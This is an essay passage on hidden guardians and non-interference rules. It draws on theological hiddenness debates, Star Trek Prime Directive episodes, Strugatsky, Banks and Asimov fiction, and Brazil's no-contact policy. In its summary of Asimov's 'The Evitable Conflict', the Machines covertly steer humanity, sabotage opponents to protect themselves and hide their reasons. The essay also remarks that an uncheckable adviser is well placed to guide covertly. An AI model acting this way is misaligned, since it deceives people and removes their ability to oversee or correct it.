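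According to a lecture published by Biblical eLearning, Murray thinks how coercive a threat is depends on how severe the punishment is, how likely it is, how soon it will come, and how clear it is to the person that the threat exists. On this account, God can keep the punishment severe and still leave people free by making its existence unclear.

Paytas (2019), in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*, considers the best objection to Murray to be that many firm believers do wrong anyway. The apostle Paul, for example, had little doubt about God and still found himself quite capable of sin. Paytas thinks Immanuel Kant had a better argument. Kant wrote that if God stood constantly before our eyes, most people would obey from fear and none from duty, and human conduct would be like a puppet show. On Paytas's reading, we could still do wrong. The problem is that doing right would never look like a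 sacrifice, because we would know that it always benefits us in the end. Kant thought people discover their freedom by feeling duty conflict with self-interest, and under these conditions they would never feel that conflict.

Lovering objects that God's hiding can prevent some people from forming a morally significant character, which hiding is supposed to make possible. Through no fault of their own, these people conclude that God doesn't exist and that nothing is therefore right or wrong. Since they don't believe there is any good to do, they can't intend to do good, and so they can't form such a character.

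Schellenberg, in *Divine Hiddenness*, goes further and treats the hiddenness as evidence that there is no God. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If God exists, he loves every person perfectly.
2. Someone who loves a person perfectly is always open to a conscious relationship with that person, if they are capable of one.
3. Nobody can take part in such a relationship without believing that the other party exists.
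4. So if God exists, everyone who is capable of the relationship and isn't resisting it believes in him.
5. Some people are capable of it, aren't resisting it, and don't believe.
6. So God doesn't exist.

Schellenberg's examples of such people include former believers who would like their faith back and members of cultures that never had the idea of a personal God. His critics reply that God may be silent for the sake of some good, such as courage, longing, or the chance to mature first. Schellenberg answers that people could gain these goods within a relationship with God, who would always have more for them to discover.

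### What carries over to a finite guardian

Murray's argument depends on overwhelming threats, not on God's perfection, so it also applies to any guardian that watches everyone and punishes severely. It doesn't apply to one that only deflects asteroids, which could introduce itself and explain that it never punishes anybody. Still, people would know that such a guardian could also steer an asteroid toward Earth, and they might hear even its polite suggestions as orders. Some coercion would remain, though much less than in Murray's case.

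Kant's argument mostly doesn't apply to a finite guardian. Such a guardian can't promise that virtue will be rewarded in eternity, so people who knew about it could still lose everything by doing the right thing. But a more modest worry about motives still applies. Dougherty and Parker (2015), in *Hiddenness of God*, report the argument that people who are certain God is "looking over their shoulder" may do the right thing for the wrong reason. The same could be true of any observer whose opinion matters to us, and scientists watch unseen for a similar reason.

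Schellenberg's proof, by contrast, depends on God's perfection. *Hiddenness of God* (Howard-Snyder 2006) describes this God as "unsurpassably good", and Schellenberg adds that he has no finite limits. A finite guardian may care about our welfare without wanting to know us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar possibility even for God, whose love might resemble a surgeon's concern for a patient more than a mother's love for her child. A finite guardian may also be unable to reveal itself gently. Schellenberg's God could give each person a quiet inner experience suited to their needs, but a fleet in orbit can't be adapted to each person who sees it. Our not knowing of a guardian therefore doesn't show that none exists.

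Schellenberg's way of testing excuses for God's hiddenness also applies to a hidden guardian. For any good that is supposed to justify the hiding, we can ask whether people could have it while knowing about the guardian. They could still learn courage, for example, if the guardian let them face their own dangers. Independent discovery is harder to preserve. Schellenberg's answer was that there would always be more of God to discover, but a finite guardian that shared everything it knew might leave people very little to find out. His answer therefore works for God but does not resolve Kuiper and Morris's worry about a guardian, although the guardian could avoid the problem by sharing less.

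Hiding can also be a matter of degree. *God's Hiddenness and the Possibility of Moral Action* (2001) finds it plausible that an intimate and lasting relationship with God would reduce our moral autonomy, but less plausible that somewhat more evidence of him would do harm. *An epistemically distant God?* asks whether a loving God would at least make it clear that he has reasons for permitting suffering, even if we can't understand them. A guardian that lets a plague run its course to protect our independence faces the same question, and would have to show that even a single message to the survivors would undermine that independence.

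Some of the goods may also be less real than they seem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Lougheed argues that people can experience privacy, independence and autonomy if God exists but hides. But someone whom a hidden guardian watches day and night can feel alone without having any privacy. If the guardian also guides her choices, she has less independence than she thinks.

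### What silence reveals about motive

Stephen Maitzen pointed out that at least 95% of people in Saudi Arabia believe in God but at most 5% of people in Thailand do, which is easier to explain by culture and politics than by a God who wants everyone to know him. This argument against God doesn't work against a hidden keeper, because nobody anywhere knows of one. That would be the case if a single rule of non-interference applied to the whole Earth, but also if there were no one out there.

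Kuiper and Morris listed three conclusions that a failed search for signals would permit: nobody more advanced than us exists, they exist but for some unknown reason can't colonise other stars, or they aren't attempting open contact and their own messages aren't coded simply. The third fits every motive in the table. A keeper would stay silent whether it was kind, curious or frightened, so we can't infer its motive from silence, or tell whether we live in a zoo or an empty Galaxy.

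History offers little evidence of whether a hidden keeper is kind or merely curious. Wars and plagues have killed many millions of people, but both a curious keeper and a kind one that steps in only to prevent extinction would have let them happen. The two would clearly act differently only if humanity were about to die out, and even our survival is inconclusive, because a secret rescue could look like luck.

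Hostile watchers would also be silent for a while. Nielsen quotes the opening of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which Martians planning an invasion study the Earth closely while people go about their business, certain that they are the masters of their world. Until the Martians attack, nobody on Earth could tell them from Ball's zookeepers.

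## Non-interference rules in fiction

We can't infer from silence what rule a hidden keeper follows, if one exists. But science fiction writers have invented such rules and put characters in situations where they are hard to obey. The best known is the Prime Directive of *Star Trek*, the long-running franchise about Starfleet, which explores space for a union of planets called the Federation.

### What the Prime Directive forbids

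The rule mainly concerns societies that have not yet invented warp drive, the franchise's faster-than-light engine. Den of Geek's *Star Trek* says Starfleet must treat their planets like nature reserves, a comparison Ball also made. Robin Wasserman, who has written for one of the recent series, sees two aims in the directive. The first is to leave another civilisation's customs alone, however offensive Starfleet finds them. The second is to protect its normal development from knowledge or technology that might radically change it, including the knowledge that aliens exist. The second aim gives a reason for hiding, which Ball's comparison did not.

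The directive first appeared in "The Return of the Archons", broadcast in February 1967. Captain Kirk finds a planet whose people obey Landru, a ruler they see only as a projection. Landru turns out to be a computer, programmed by a leader of that name who had saved his people from war 6,000 years earlier. When Kirk proposes destroying it, his first officer, Spock, reminds him of the directive. Kirk replies that it protects only a living, growing culture. He persuades the computer to destroy itself and leaves advisers behind to help rebuild the society. The episode therefore introduced both the rule and its first exception, which Kirk used to remove a machine guardian. The exception can cover many cases, because the visitor decides which cultures are growing.

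The 1968 episode "Bread and Circuses" gave a short version of the rule, which the official *Star Trek* website repeats in its guide *Strange New Worlds 101*. Officers may not identify themselves or their mission, interfere with a planet's social development, or mention space, other worlds or more advanced civilisations.

A longer text of the directive did not appear until January 2022, in "First Con-tact", an episode of the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy*. The series writer Aaron Waltke announced that this was the entire directive, according to Redshirts Always Die's *Star Trek* (2022). But it can't be quite complete, because Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia of the franchise, notes that another series mentions 47 sub-orders, and the text on screen refers to an appendix that would specify how developed a society has to be.

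Section 1 of the text repeats the older prohibitions for societies below that level and extends the ban on interference to cultural and technological development. If the society has already learned about space and other worlds, these rules lapse and Section 2 applies. Section 2 requires officers to study a society's laws and customs before dealing with it, stay within its restrictions, and not interfere with its social development.

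Section 1 protects a society's ignorance only while it lasts, and doesn't require anyone to restore it afterward. It also doesn't mention volcanoes, plagues or asteroids. Someone who read only this section might conclude that Starfleet must not guide a young society covertly or help it openly, but may protect it from an asteroid if nobody notices. In most of the episodes, the rule is stricter than that.

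### Four hard cases

In "Who Watches the Watchers" (1989), anthropologists are studying a Bronze Age people, the Mintakans, from a post hidden behind a holographic wall. According to Memory Alpha's *Who Watches The Watchers (episode)*, the post's reactor fails and the wall goes down. A Mintakan called Liko looks inside, gets an electric shock and falls from a cliff. A starship's doctor takes him aboard, heals him and tries to erase his memory, but he remembers everything. Having seen Captain Picard giving orders, Liko decides that Picard is the Overseer, a god from old legends. He starts converting his neighbours, whose ancestors stopped believing in the supernatural millennia ago.

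One of the anthropologists advises Picard to play along and show the Mintakans a sign, since the damage has been done. Picard refuses to send them back to superstition and fear. He brings their leader, Nuria, aboard and tells her the truth. Seeing her planet from above only half persuades her, but she understands that he isn't a god when she watches one of his patients die. Liko believes it only after shooting an arrow into Picard's shoulder. Picard then shows the Mintakans the observation post, explains the directive, and has his crew dismantle the post.

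Picard bases his decision on the judgement that a true belief in a stronger neighbour will harm the Mintakans less than a false belief in a god. His decision creates an exception that lets officers interfere to repair earlier interference, even by revealing themselves. Liko later admits that his own reaction shows why the Federation should stay hidden, but I doubt the episode supports him.

The Mintakans drew false conclusions from a glimpse of their observers that nobody had explained, and they coped well once somebody explained it. The story is therefore a better argument against poor concealment than against letting people know they are being observed.

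"Pen Pals", from the same year, concerns a planet that is breaking apart. The android officer Data picks up a weak radio signal in which a girl, Sarjenka, asks whether anybody is out there. He answers "Yes", and they talk for eight weeks before he tells Picard. Memory Alpha's *Pen Pals (episode)* describes the senior officers' debate that follows. Worf holds that the directive is absolute. Dr Pulaski calls such rigidity callous and a little cowardly. Picard urges caution because nobody can foresee the consequences of a rescue, and Riker wonders whether people have any right to interfere with a cosmic plan, if there is one. DeCandido (2011), in *Star Trek*, thinks this may be the best discussion of the directive in any episode.

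Picard decides against a rescue and orders Data to end the contact. Then the officers hear Sarjenka begging for help, and Picard rules that the directive does not apply when someone asks for help. The crew stabilise the planet from orbit. Data has meanwhile brought the girl aboard, so Pulaski erases her memory of the ship before Data takes her home.

The exception is that Starfleet may help those who ask. This takes account of their wishes but leaves the earlier arguments against intervening unresolved. If nobody can foresee the results of saving a planet, a child's request doesn't make them more predictable. The exception also favours societies that happen to have radio, although a village without a transmitter can be just as frightened. Even with radio, Sarjenka was heard only because Data was experimenting with the ship's sensors, and she isn't allowed to remember that anyone replied.

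In "Homeward" (1994), the planet Boraal II will lose its atmosphere within 38 hours. Worf's foster brother, Nikolai Rozhenko, has been observing a village there and wants to protect it, arguing that the directive exists to let cultures survive and grow. Picard refuses, and the crew watch the atmosphere disappear. They then discover that Rozhenko has secretly moved the villagers into the ship's holodeck, a room that simulates surroundings, where they believe they are still in their own caves. According to Memory Alpha, he plans to change the simulated landscape gradually as they walk, so that they seem to reach a distant valley. The crew will then settle them on another planet. Picard is furious but sees no alternative.

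The simulation keeps failing. When a flickering grid appears in a pool of water, Worf passes it off as a good omen. Vorin, the village's chronicler, finds the door and walks out into the ship. His brain is too unfamiliar for the doctor to erase his memory, so he has to choose between staying aboard among strangers and going home to keep the secret for life. He can't bear either, and kills himself. The others settle on the new planet and never suspect that they have left the old one.

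Picard bases his first decision on the rule alone, and his second on the fact that somebody has already broken it. Anyone willing to act first and confess later can use this exception, because Starfleet won't undo a rescue by killing the people rescued. Vorin's death shows the harm of learning the truth alone. The Mintakans learned it together and could talk about it, but Vorin would have had to lie to everyone he knew or risk being thought mad.

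"Dear Doctor" (2002) takes place before Starfleet has a non-interference directive. The Valakians are dying of a genetic disease that will make them extinct within two centuries. They share their planet with the Menk, who are immune, less advanced, and dependent on them. The ship's doctor, Phlox, finds a cure but argues against giving it to the Valakians. According to Memory Alpha's *Dear Doctor (episode)*, he reasons that they have reached an evolutionary dead end and that the Menk can flourish only without them. Captain Archer first insists that a doctor must help the suffering, then changes his mind overnight. He gives the Valakians medicine for their symptoms but withholds the cure and the warp drive they could use to look for help elsewhere.

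This is the harshest of the four decisions. The Valakians had already met two starfaring species and had asked for help, so they would have qualified under both the exposure clause and the exception from "Pen Pals". Archer refuses on the grounds that people should respect nature's choice. But evolution is only a matter of which lineages leave descendants, and it doesn't entitle the Menk to the planet. A more defensible reason would be that outsiders shouldn't decide which of two peoples prevails, though withholding a cure they already have comes close to deciding that. Giving the Valakians medicine is hard to reconcile with either reason, because it is also interference, even though it won't save their descendants.

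### Societies that steer

The brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky started from the opposite policy. In their novels, a peaceful communist Earth sends agents to live in disguise among less advanced peoples and improve their history. The later books call these agents progressors.

*Hard to Be a God* (1964) follows one such agent, who lives as the nobleman Don Rumata in a medieval kingdom where a minister is hunting down educated people. Rumata may smuggle scholars to safety, but he may not kill or take power. He asks one scholar, the physician Budakh, what he would request from a god. Budakh suggests plenty of food, then other gifts, and each time Rumata explains that the strong would seize the gift or that people would stop striving. Budakh finally says that a god should either remake people entirely or leave them to go their own way, but Rumata can do neither. After the woman he loves is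 murdered, he cuts his way through the city with his swords, and his colleagues take him back to Earth.

Rumata's restrictions are meant to keep his guidance gentle, but they also require him to live for years beside cruelty that he could quickly stop, and the system fails because he can't keep to them. Hidden guardians need a rule that they can keep following while they live among the people they protect. *Star Trek*'s observers have the same problem, since Rozhenko broke the rule after living among the people he was supposed to watch.

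In the Strugatskys' *The Time Wanderers* (1985–86), an Earth security organisation suspects that the Wanderers, an ancient and elusive civilisation, are doing to humanity what human progressors do to other civilisations. The investigator Toivo Glumov, a former progressor, looks for the kind of operation he would have run. He studies unexplained events, including one in which strange creatures appear at a holiday settlement and most people flee in terror while a few are unharmed, as though somebody were sorting them. He is right that a hidden group is at work, but its members are people born on Earth who have developed far beyond the rest and are looking for others like themselves. Glumov turns out to be one of them and eventually disappears.

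Ball reasoned from how people treat animals to how aliens might treat us, but Glumov reversed the method, starting from his own tradecraft and working out what traces it would leave. He found real patterns but was wrong about who was behind them and why, because he could recognise only the kind of interference he knew.

The Culture, the rich interstellar society of Iain M. Banks's novels, also routinely interferes in other societies because it believes it can make them kinder. In his novella *The State of the Art* (1989), one of its ships, run by an artificial mind, secretly visits Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma, a crew member, wants the Culture to step in before humanity destroys itself, but the Culture decides to leave Earth alone as a control case, an untouched planet to compare with those it has changed.

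The Culture's motive for leaving Earth alone as a control is respectable, because a society that interferes everywhere can never learn whether its interference helps. But it could learn little from one planet. Suppose that two thirds of civilisations survive their dangerous period unaided and nine tenths survive with help (the numbers are invented). Earth's survival would fit either figure. By the usual statistical standards, the Culture would need roughly fifty helped planets and fifty unhelped ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would expect civilisations on about seventeen of the unhelped planets to die, including about twelve that it could have saved.

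In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines guide humanity by managing the world's economy. They obey a law against harming people, and war and famine have ended. Then small errors appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. The world's leader, Stephen Byerley, suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Each error removes some opponent from a position of influence, and so protects the Machines, which humanity now needs. They do as little harm as possible, and they don't explain themselves because the explanation might also do harm.

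Everyone in this story knows that the Machines exist and what their official job is. The Machines conceal only that they have begun to choose humanity's direction, so covert guidance doesn't require a hidden guardian. A trusted adviser whose advice people can't check is even better placed to guide them covertly, since nobody wonders where the influence comes from.

*The End of Eternity* (1955) shows a similar arrangement failing. Eternity is an organisation outside time whose members alter history to prevent suffering, making the smallest change that will work. Ordinary people think it merely runs trade between the centuries. Its planners keep choosing safety, and spaceflight keeps disappearing from the histories they approve. Noÿs Lambent, a woman from the far future, tells the hero that, as a result, other species have taken the stars by the time humanity reaches them, and humanity loses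 heart and dies out. The damage comes from the changes together, so reviewing each one separately would have found nothing wrong. Noÿs, who has also been intervening in secret, persuades the hero to allow a history in which Eternity never exists.

### When contact may begin

*Star Trek* usually sets the threshold for contact at warp drive, more because a society with starships will soon meet its neighbours anyway than because warp drive shows wisdom. Starfleet can use the threshold to judge when hiding will stop working, but not whether learning of other civilisations will harm the society.

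Two Star Trek episodes show that a society can reach or approach warp technology before it is ready for contact. In "First Contact" (1991), Starfleet visits a people on the verge of warp flight. Their leaders decide that their society isn't ready, ask the visitors to leave without announcing themselves, and agree to postpone their own warp engine. The weaker society therefore sets the date of contact, or at least a few of its members do on behalf of everyone else. In "Strange New Worlds" (2022), a people who have seen a distant starship battle work out the physics of warp drive and use it to build a bomb. They have the required knowledge but are still close to destroying themselves.

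The societies that steer others have no comparable threshold. Rumata's superiors have no date for introducing themselves, and Eternity's planners remove spaceflight, which keeps humanity from ever reaching the stage at which it might outgrow them. A guardian that guides a society while waiting for it to mature controls how long the wait lasts.

### Volcanoes, asteroids and weather

The Prime Directive is least settled on natural disasters. Memory Alpha's *Non interference protocol* lists rescuing a society from a known natural disaster as forbidden, even if the society will otherwise die out, unless it has warp drive and has formally asked for help. In "Pen Pals", Sarjenka's people have no warp drive, and a child's radio call is hardly a formal request, so the rescue breaks the rule as the encyclopedia states it.

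In other stories the crew go further and try to prevent a natural disaster. In "The Paradise Syndrome" (1968) Kirk's ship comes to a planet to stop an asteroid from hitting it, and nobody mentions the directive. In the film *Star Trek Into Darkness* (2013) the crew try to quiet a volcano before it wipes out a people who know nothing of space. But Kirk has to reveal the ship to save Spock, and the people he has rescued begin to worship it.

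The lenient reading fits the directive's stated purpose better. Secretly stopping a volcano introduces no foreign ideas or technology, and a people who have died out have no natural development left to protect. Picard's point about foresight supports the strict reading, since a saved species will go on to affect others, but the same argument would count equally against curing anyone of any disease.

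Permanent shielding, unlike deflecting an asteroid, needs upkeep, and people can't repair something they don't know they have. In "Whistlespeak" (2024), visitors once built five weather towers, disguised as mountains, to bring rain to a dry planet and keep off sandstorms. Four have failed and the last is failing. The inhabitants don't know the towers are machines. They have made a religion of them and are about to sacrifice people for rain. The captain decides to reveal herself, partly to save a friend and partly because the inhabitants will die out unless they learn to maintain the tower.

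### Who may make an exception

In Starfleet, the captain on the spot usually decides how to apply the rule and then justifies the decision in the ship's log. Memory Alpha describes penalties ranging from a reprimand to a court martial, but notes that many prominent offenders went unpunished. *Discovery's General Order One Is Likely Evolving Into the Prime Directive* (2019) reports that Erika Lippoldt, a writer on *Star Trek: Discovery*, explained that captains in the earlier period had more leeway in enforcing the rule. This discretion lets captains respond to unforeseen cases, but it also means that whether a dying planet is saved can depend on which captain is nearest.

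The secret Omega Directive suspends the Prime Directive whenever a captain finds a certain particle that could make warp travel impossible. A threat to the Federation's way of life therefore overrides the rule automatically, while it is debatable whether the extinction of a protected people should. The Prime Directive also doesn't bind ordinary Federation citizens, and Starfleet may not forcibly remove them from a planet where they are interfering. A strict rule for officials therefore wouldn't guarantee that even a single civilisation stayed silent.

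The people most affected almost never have a say, because asking them would reveal the secret. The request in "Pen Pals" and the refusal in "First Contact" are exceptions, and both depend on earlier contact. Elsewhere the guardians judge their own actions. The Machines decide what counts as harm, and Eternity's planners decide what counts as an improvement.

### How far stories count as evidence

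Fiction writers can make any policy succeed, whatever would happen in a real society. Varoufakis (2021), in *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine*, observes that when breaking the Prime Directive turned out well, the screenwriters took care to show that the good came despite the violation. Other writers have let the violation itself do good. In "Strange New Worlds", Captain Pike reveals his ship to the people with the bomb, and they give up fighting and start building starships.

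The ending of "Dear Doctor" changed for reasons unrelated to medical ethics. In the script's final draft, Phlox hides the cure from Archer and lies to him about it, so the captain never makes the choice. *Dear Doctor* (2022), a review of the episode, reports that executives at the network UPN demanded a different ending. The actor who played Phlox recalled that the network wanted the crew to support the captain's decisions. The change moved responsibility for an extinction from Phlox, who had deceived his captain, to Archer, who now agrees with him.

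Television writers also choose cases for their drama. An episode in which the crew obeyed the directive and flew on would be dull, so we can't use the frequent violations on screen to estimate how often a real keeper would break its own rule. Similarly, Asimov had secret management end war in a 1950 story and doom humanity in a 1955 one, but neither is evidence about which would happen.

The stories are more reliable about the rules themselves. "Pen Pals" shows that a ban based on unforeseeable consequences can't consistently make an exception for pleas for help, and this holds whatever happens to Sarjenka's planet. "Whistlespeak" shows that a secret shield needs someone to maintain it. Anyone proposing a real non-interference rule would have to deal with both problems.

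## What no-contact policies for isolated peoples show

Brazil has had a non-interference rule for isolated peoples since 1987. These are Indigenous groups that keep no regular relations with the society around them, and the rule tells officials to protect them without making contact. Scientific American's *Prime Directive for the Last Americans* applied the name of the *Star Trek* rule to this policy. Unlike the fictional rule, Brazil's has a budget, armed opponents and a record of results.

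### From seeking contact to avoiding it

For most of the twentieth century, the Brazilian government sent scouts called sertanistas into the forest to arrange peaceful meetings, often because it wanted to build a road or a dam there. *Isolated groups*, from Indigenous Peoples in Brazil, reports that officials contacted the Panará in 1973 to make way for a highway, and that only 87 of 400 people were left to move to a reserve. It also reports that the Waimiri Atroari fell from around 3,000 people to 500 during the building of another highway.

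In Mongabay's *Q&A with Sydney Possuelo* (2023), Possuelo, who worked as a sertanista for FUNAI, the federal agency for Indigenous affairs, describes the expedition that changed his mind. In December 1979, the Arara people wounded several FUNAI workers with arrows. Possuelo took over and asked for medical staff, a helicopter and the removal of invaders from the area. Nine months later, some of the Arara approached his team. When a few began to cough, the team gave them antibiotics, but others had already gone back into the forest. Search parties found some of them dead, including a woman whose small daughter was still trying to nurse.

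In June 1987 Possuelo organised a meeting of sertanistas, who decided that FUNAI should contact a group only if it was at risk. FUNAI replaced its contact teams with "protection fronts", which guard the land, so in principle the policy shields isolated groups. Disease was the main reason for the change, but Possuelo had also seen people who were once proud and self-sufficient begging by the roadside a year after contact. He told the government that guarding borders was more practical than supporting people indefinitely.

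Possuelo also asked why Brazil couldn't do for a unique people what it already did for threatened animals. Ball compared us to animals in a reserve too, but the comparison leaves out that isolated peoples can decide whether they want contact and have ways of telling outsiders.

### Watching without meeting

To protect isolated peoples, FUNAI has to know roughly where they are. Superinteressante's *Arqueologia do presente* explains that FUNAI's staff fly over villages to estimate numbers. On the ground, they examine what people leave behind, and retreat if they hear voices. A hammock tied to an unusually strong stake suggests a pregnant woman, and stakes for a tiny hammock later suggest that the baby has been born. If a group seems to be moving east, FUNAI can build a guard post there before the group runs into gold miners.

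Daniel Cangussu, who has followed the traces of the Hi-Merimã people for years, says the children he monitored in 2010 are now adults. He knows a good deal about families who never chose to tell him anything, so even careful protection takes away some of their privacy.

Confirmation is slow, and the state requires proof before it acts. FUNAI has 114 records of isolated groups in the Brazilian Amazon but has confirmed only 29, according to Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados*. In O Povo's *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025), the anthropologist Fábio Ribeiro argues that this backlog leaves people exposed, because they receive protection only once FUNAI has enough evidence that they exist. A FUNAI official replies that many unconfirmed groups already live inside protected areas. Even after confirmation, help can be slow. FUNAI confirmed the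 existence of the Kawahiva people in 1999 but began marking the boundaries of their land on the ground only in 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos*.

India has an easier border to define, because the Sentinelese live on an island, North Sentinel, in the Bay of Bengal. They often shoot arrows at strangers who approach. According to Superinteressante, India has banned visits since the 1960s to protect both the visitors and the islanders. Boats must stay at least five nautical miles (just over nine kilometres) away.

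### How many people die after contact

In *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) collected records of 117 epidemics in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. In the median epidemic, 32 of 180 people (18%) died within a year. The mean death rate was 25%, and rates ranged from under 1% to 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the epidemics.

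These are death rates per epidemic, not deaths per contact. The data would omit any contact that made nobody ill and any epidemic that left no one to report it. The records also include later outbreaks, half of them eight years or more after contact.

Walker and his co-authors fitted a curve for the share of a population that an epidemic kills per year when it strikes *x* years after contact:

0.26 × e^(−0.036*x*).

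This gives a death rate of 26% for an epidemic in the year of contact and about 20% for one seven years later, seven years being the average gap between epidemics. Together, the two would kill about 41% of the original population, ignoring births. Censuses of 24 Brazilian populations show a similar average decline of 43% after contact (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014, *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*). The match is only rough support, since the two studies share some sources and the curve explains just a fifth of the variation.

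Most of the surviving populations began growing again within ten years and eventually grew by about 4% a year, a rate that doubles a population in 18 years. But these censuses don't include peoples who died out.

Another fifty years of isolation would leave people just as vulnerable to outside diseases. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) uses mathematical models to study similar disasters in the Pacific, and attributes the extreme death rates to isolation from disease, not to a lack of inherited resistance. In a population that has never met an infection, nearly everyone can fall ill at once, leaving nobody to fetch food or look after the children. The outsiders therefore have to do most of the preparation for contact, whereas in the nursery version of the zoo hypothesis the isolated population has to become ready.

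Kim Hill, an anthropologist at Arizona State University and a co-author of the mortality study, was present within weeks of several first contacts. He reports that round-the-clock medical care and food can bring deaths close to zero. One Aché band in Paraguay lost one of its 25 people after contact in 1978, and another lost none of its 35. But the care has to last. Missionaries looked after the Yora people of Peru well for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of Yora died within a few weeks.

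### The argument over planned contact

In June 2015, Hill and Robert Walker published an editorial in *Science*, *Protecting isolated tribes*, which called for governments to plan contact instead of avoiding it. Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises their case. Loggers, miners and drug smugglers will eventually reach isolated peoples, so a government that leaves these peoples alone exposes them to the worst kind of contact. It should instead send doctors and cultural translators prepared to stay for at least a year.

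In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to track the gardens and village clearings of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was clearly growing. The other seven, each with fewer than 120 people, showed no sizable growth. The researchers recommend contact when a population isn't growing and the government can organise it well. If the government can't, they recommend that it improve its protection and its plans.

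The satellite evidence does not fully support the study's warning of "imminent extinction". A group that clears a hectare or two a year could grow or shrink without much visible change, and people under pressure may give up gardens and live by hunting. According to the study, this second possibility is unlikely to change the result. A lack of growth also does not mean that a population is shrinking.

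Walker and Hill have better evidence in the Brazilian censuses. Hamilton and colleagues had estimates for 22 of the populations from an average of 45 years before peaceful contact, and these were 5.5 times as large as the populations at contact. If the estimates are sound, these populations shrank by over 80% while still officially isolated. Isolation did not keep them safe from violence and disease. But the census figures can't show that planned contact would have been better than keeping the intruders out.

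Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru rejected the proposal as "dangerous and illegal" in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. An Aché organisation signed it, although Hill's best results came from contact with the Aché. The signatories blame the danger on invasion and theft of land, and insist that the peoples themselves have the right to decide about contact. Jo Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that FUNAI also objected, in an open letter signed by 18 experts.

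In *Isolated tribes*, a reply in *Science*, Conrad Feather (2015) doubted that doctors would stay in control of a contact plan. Oil companies and loggers want access to isolated peoples' land, and some governments want them to have it. Peru had already opened about a third of the Yora's reserve to gas extraction, even though its official policy was to leave isolated peoples alone. In a letter printed beside Feather's, the anthropologist John Bodley added that contacted peoples could simply end up among the world's poor.

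The campaign group Survival International goes further in *A Dangerous Controversy*, calling outsiders' attempts at contact "always fatal". That claim is too strong if Hill's account of the second Aché band is right, though Survival International regards the cases he chose as catastrophes.

Despite the tone of the debate, Feather agrees with Walker and Hill that isolated peoples have a slim chance without far better protection. They disagree partly about whether a government is more likely to keep a promise to guard a long border or a promise to keep doctors in a remote village for decades. A village is smaller than a border, so medical care might be possible where guarding has failed. But a government that won't pay for guards may not pay for doctors either, and if the doctors leave early, the result can be worse than if they had never come.

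Ethnoground's *The decade of contact* (2017) argues that the dispute over contact became a false choice between forcing it and doing nothing. Brazil's policy never quite fit either option. In 1996 Possuelo arranged peaceful meetings with one clan of the Korubo, a people who had fought intruders for decades. He left a larger Korubo group deeper in the forest alone because he thought it was unlikely to meet outsiders.

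### How the rule fails

In an October 2025 report, Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries. The report estimates that logging threatens nearly 65% of them, mining about 40% and agribusiness around 20%, according to PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025). The report's bleakest forecast is the title of a Popular Science article, *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036*. The count can only be approximate, and the forecast depends heavily on what governments do next.

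Some people break the rule out of conviction or for attention. John Chau, an American missionary, tried repeatedly to reach the Sentinelese in 2018, and they killed him. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed briefly on North Sentinel and left a coconut and a can of cola on the beach. He met nobody, and Indian police arrested him. The threat of punishment is unlikely to stop someone who is willing to die for his mission. Even a friendly visitor could bring influenza, so a single violation may cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

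Loggers and miners come for money, so guards can discourage them by making the work risky or unprofitable. Without guards, the land's legal status may not keep them out. Ituna-Itatá, a restricted territory in the Brazilian state of Pará, suffered a wave of invasions between 2016 and 2019 and was at one point the most deforested Indigenous land in the country. O Povo also cites a Brazilian television survey that found applications for mining permits surrounding 80% of 55 groups that FUNAI has confirmed or is studying.

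Governments can also undo their own rules. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* reports that the Peruvian government, which was responsible for the Yora's reserve, approved 21 more gas wells there in January 2014, when three were already operating.

A keeper's non-interference directive could also fail because of a believer, a profiteer or a change of policy at the top. The number of parties that have to obey for the silence to hold is a separate problem. Breaches of no-contact policies on Earth don't reveal a secret, because isolated peoples already know that outsiders exist.

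### Whose choice it is

Isolated peoples generally know that others exist. Priscilla Oliveira, an anthropologist at Survival International, points out in Superinteressante that they hear outsiders and see aeroplanes. When a FUNAI team filmed some Kawahiva in 2011, a child noticed the team and shouted a word the group uses for "enemy". Other groups weave barriers of branches across their paths, which trackers understand as a request to keep out.

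No-contact policies can rest on a choice that isolated peoples have made themselves, though often under terrible pressure. Many are descended from survivors of massacres. Hill reports that people he interviewed after contact said they had stayed isolated mainly from fear of being killed or enslaved, and that they wanted tools and new ideas. He couldn't interview anyone who had died as a result of contact or who still refused it. Fear can also be a good reason to choose isolation, particularly when armed men are still cutting down the forest.

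Isolated people can also change their minds about contact. On 16 November 2026, a group of isolated Awá approached a guard post in the Arariboia territory in north-eastern Brazil, asked for yams and went back into the forest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Troubling' Sign as Isolated Awá Seek Yams in Rare Contact* (2026). In dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026), Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples suggests that it may have been a call for help, since loggers and miners can hem isolated groups in. Nobody has confirmed this, and the Awá and the Guajajara villagers who met them could hardly understand each other. FUNAI alerted health staff, told its people not to force contact, and noted that one brief meeting doesn't mean a group has given up its isolation.

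The girl in "Pen Pals" asked for help in words Picard could understand, whereas FUNAI has to guess what a request for yams means. But the Awá knew where to find somebody to ask, and they could leave when they had finished. A concealed keeper takes both options away from the people it watches. It can't treat their silence as a wish to be left alone, because they don't know anybody is there to answer, and so it has made the choice for them even if it says it is respecting theirs.

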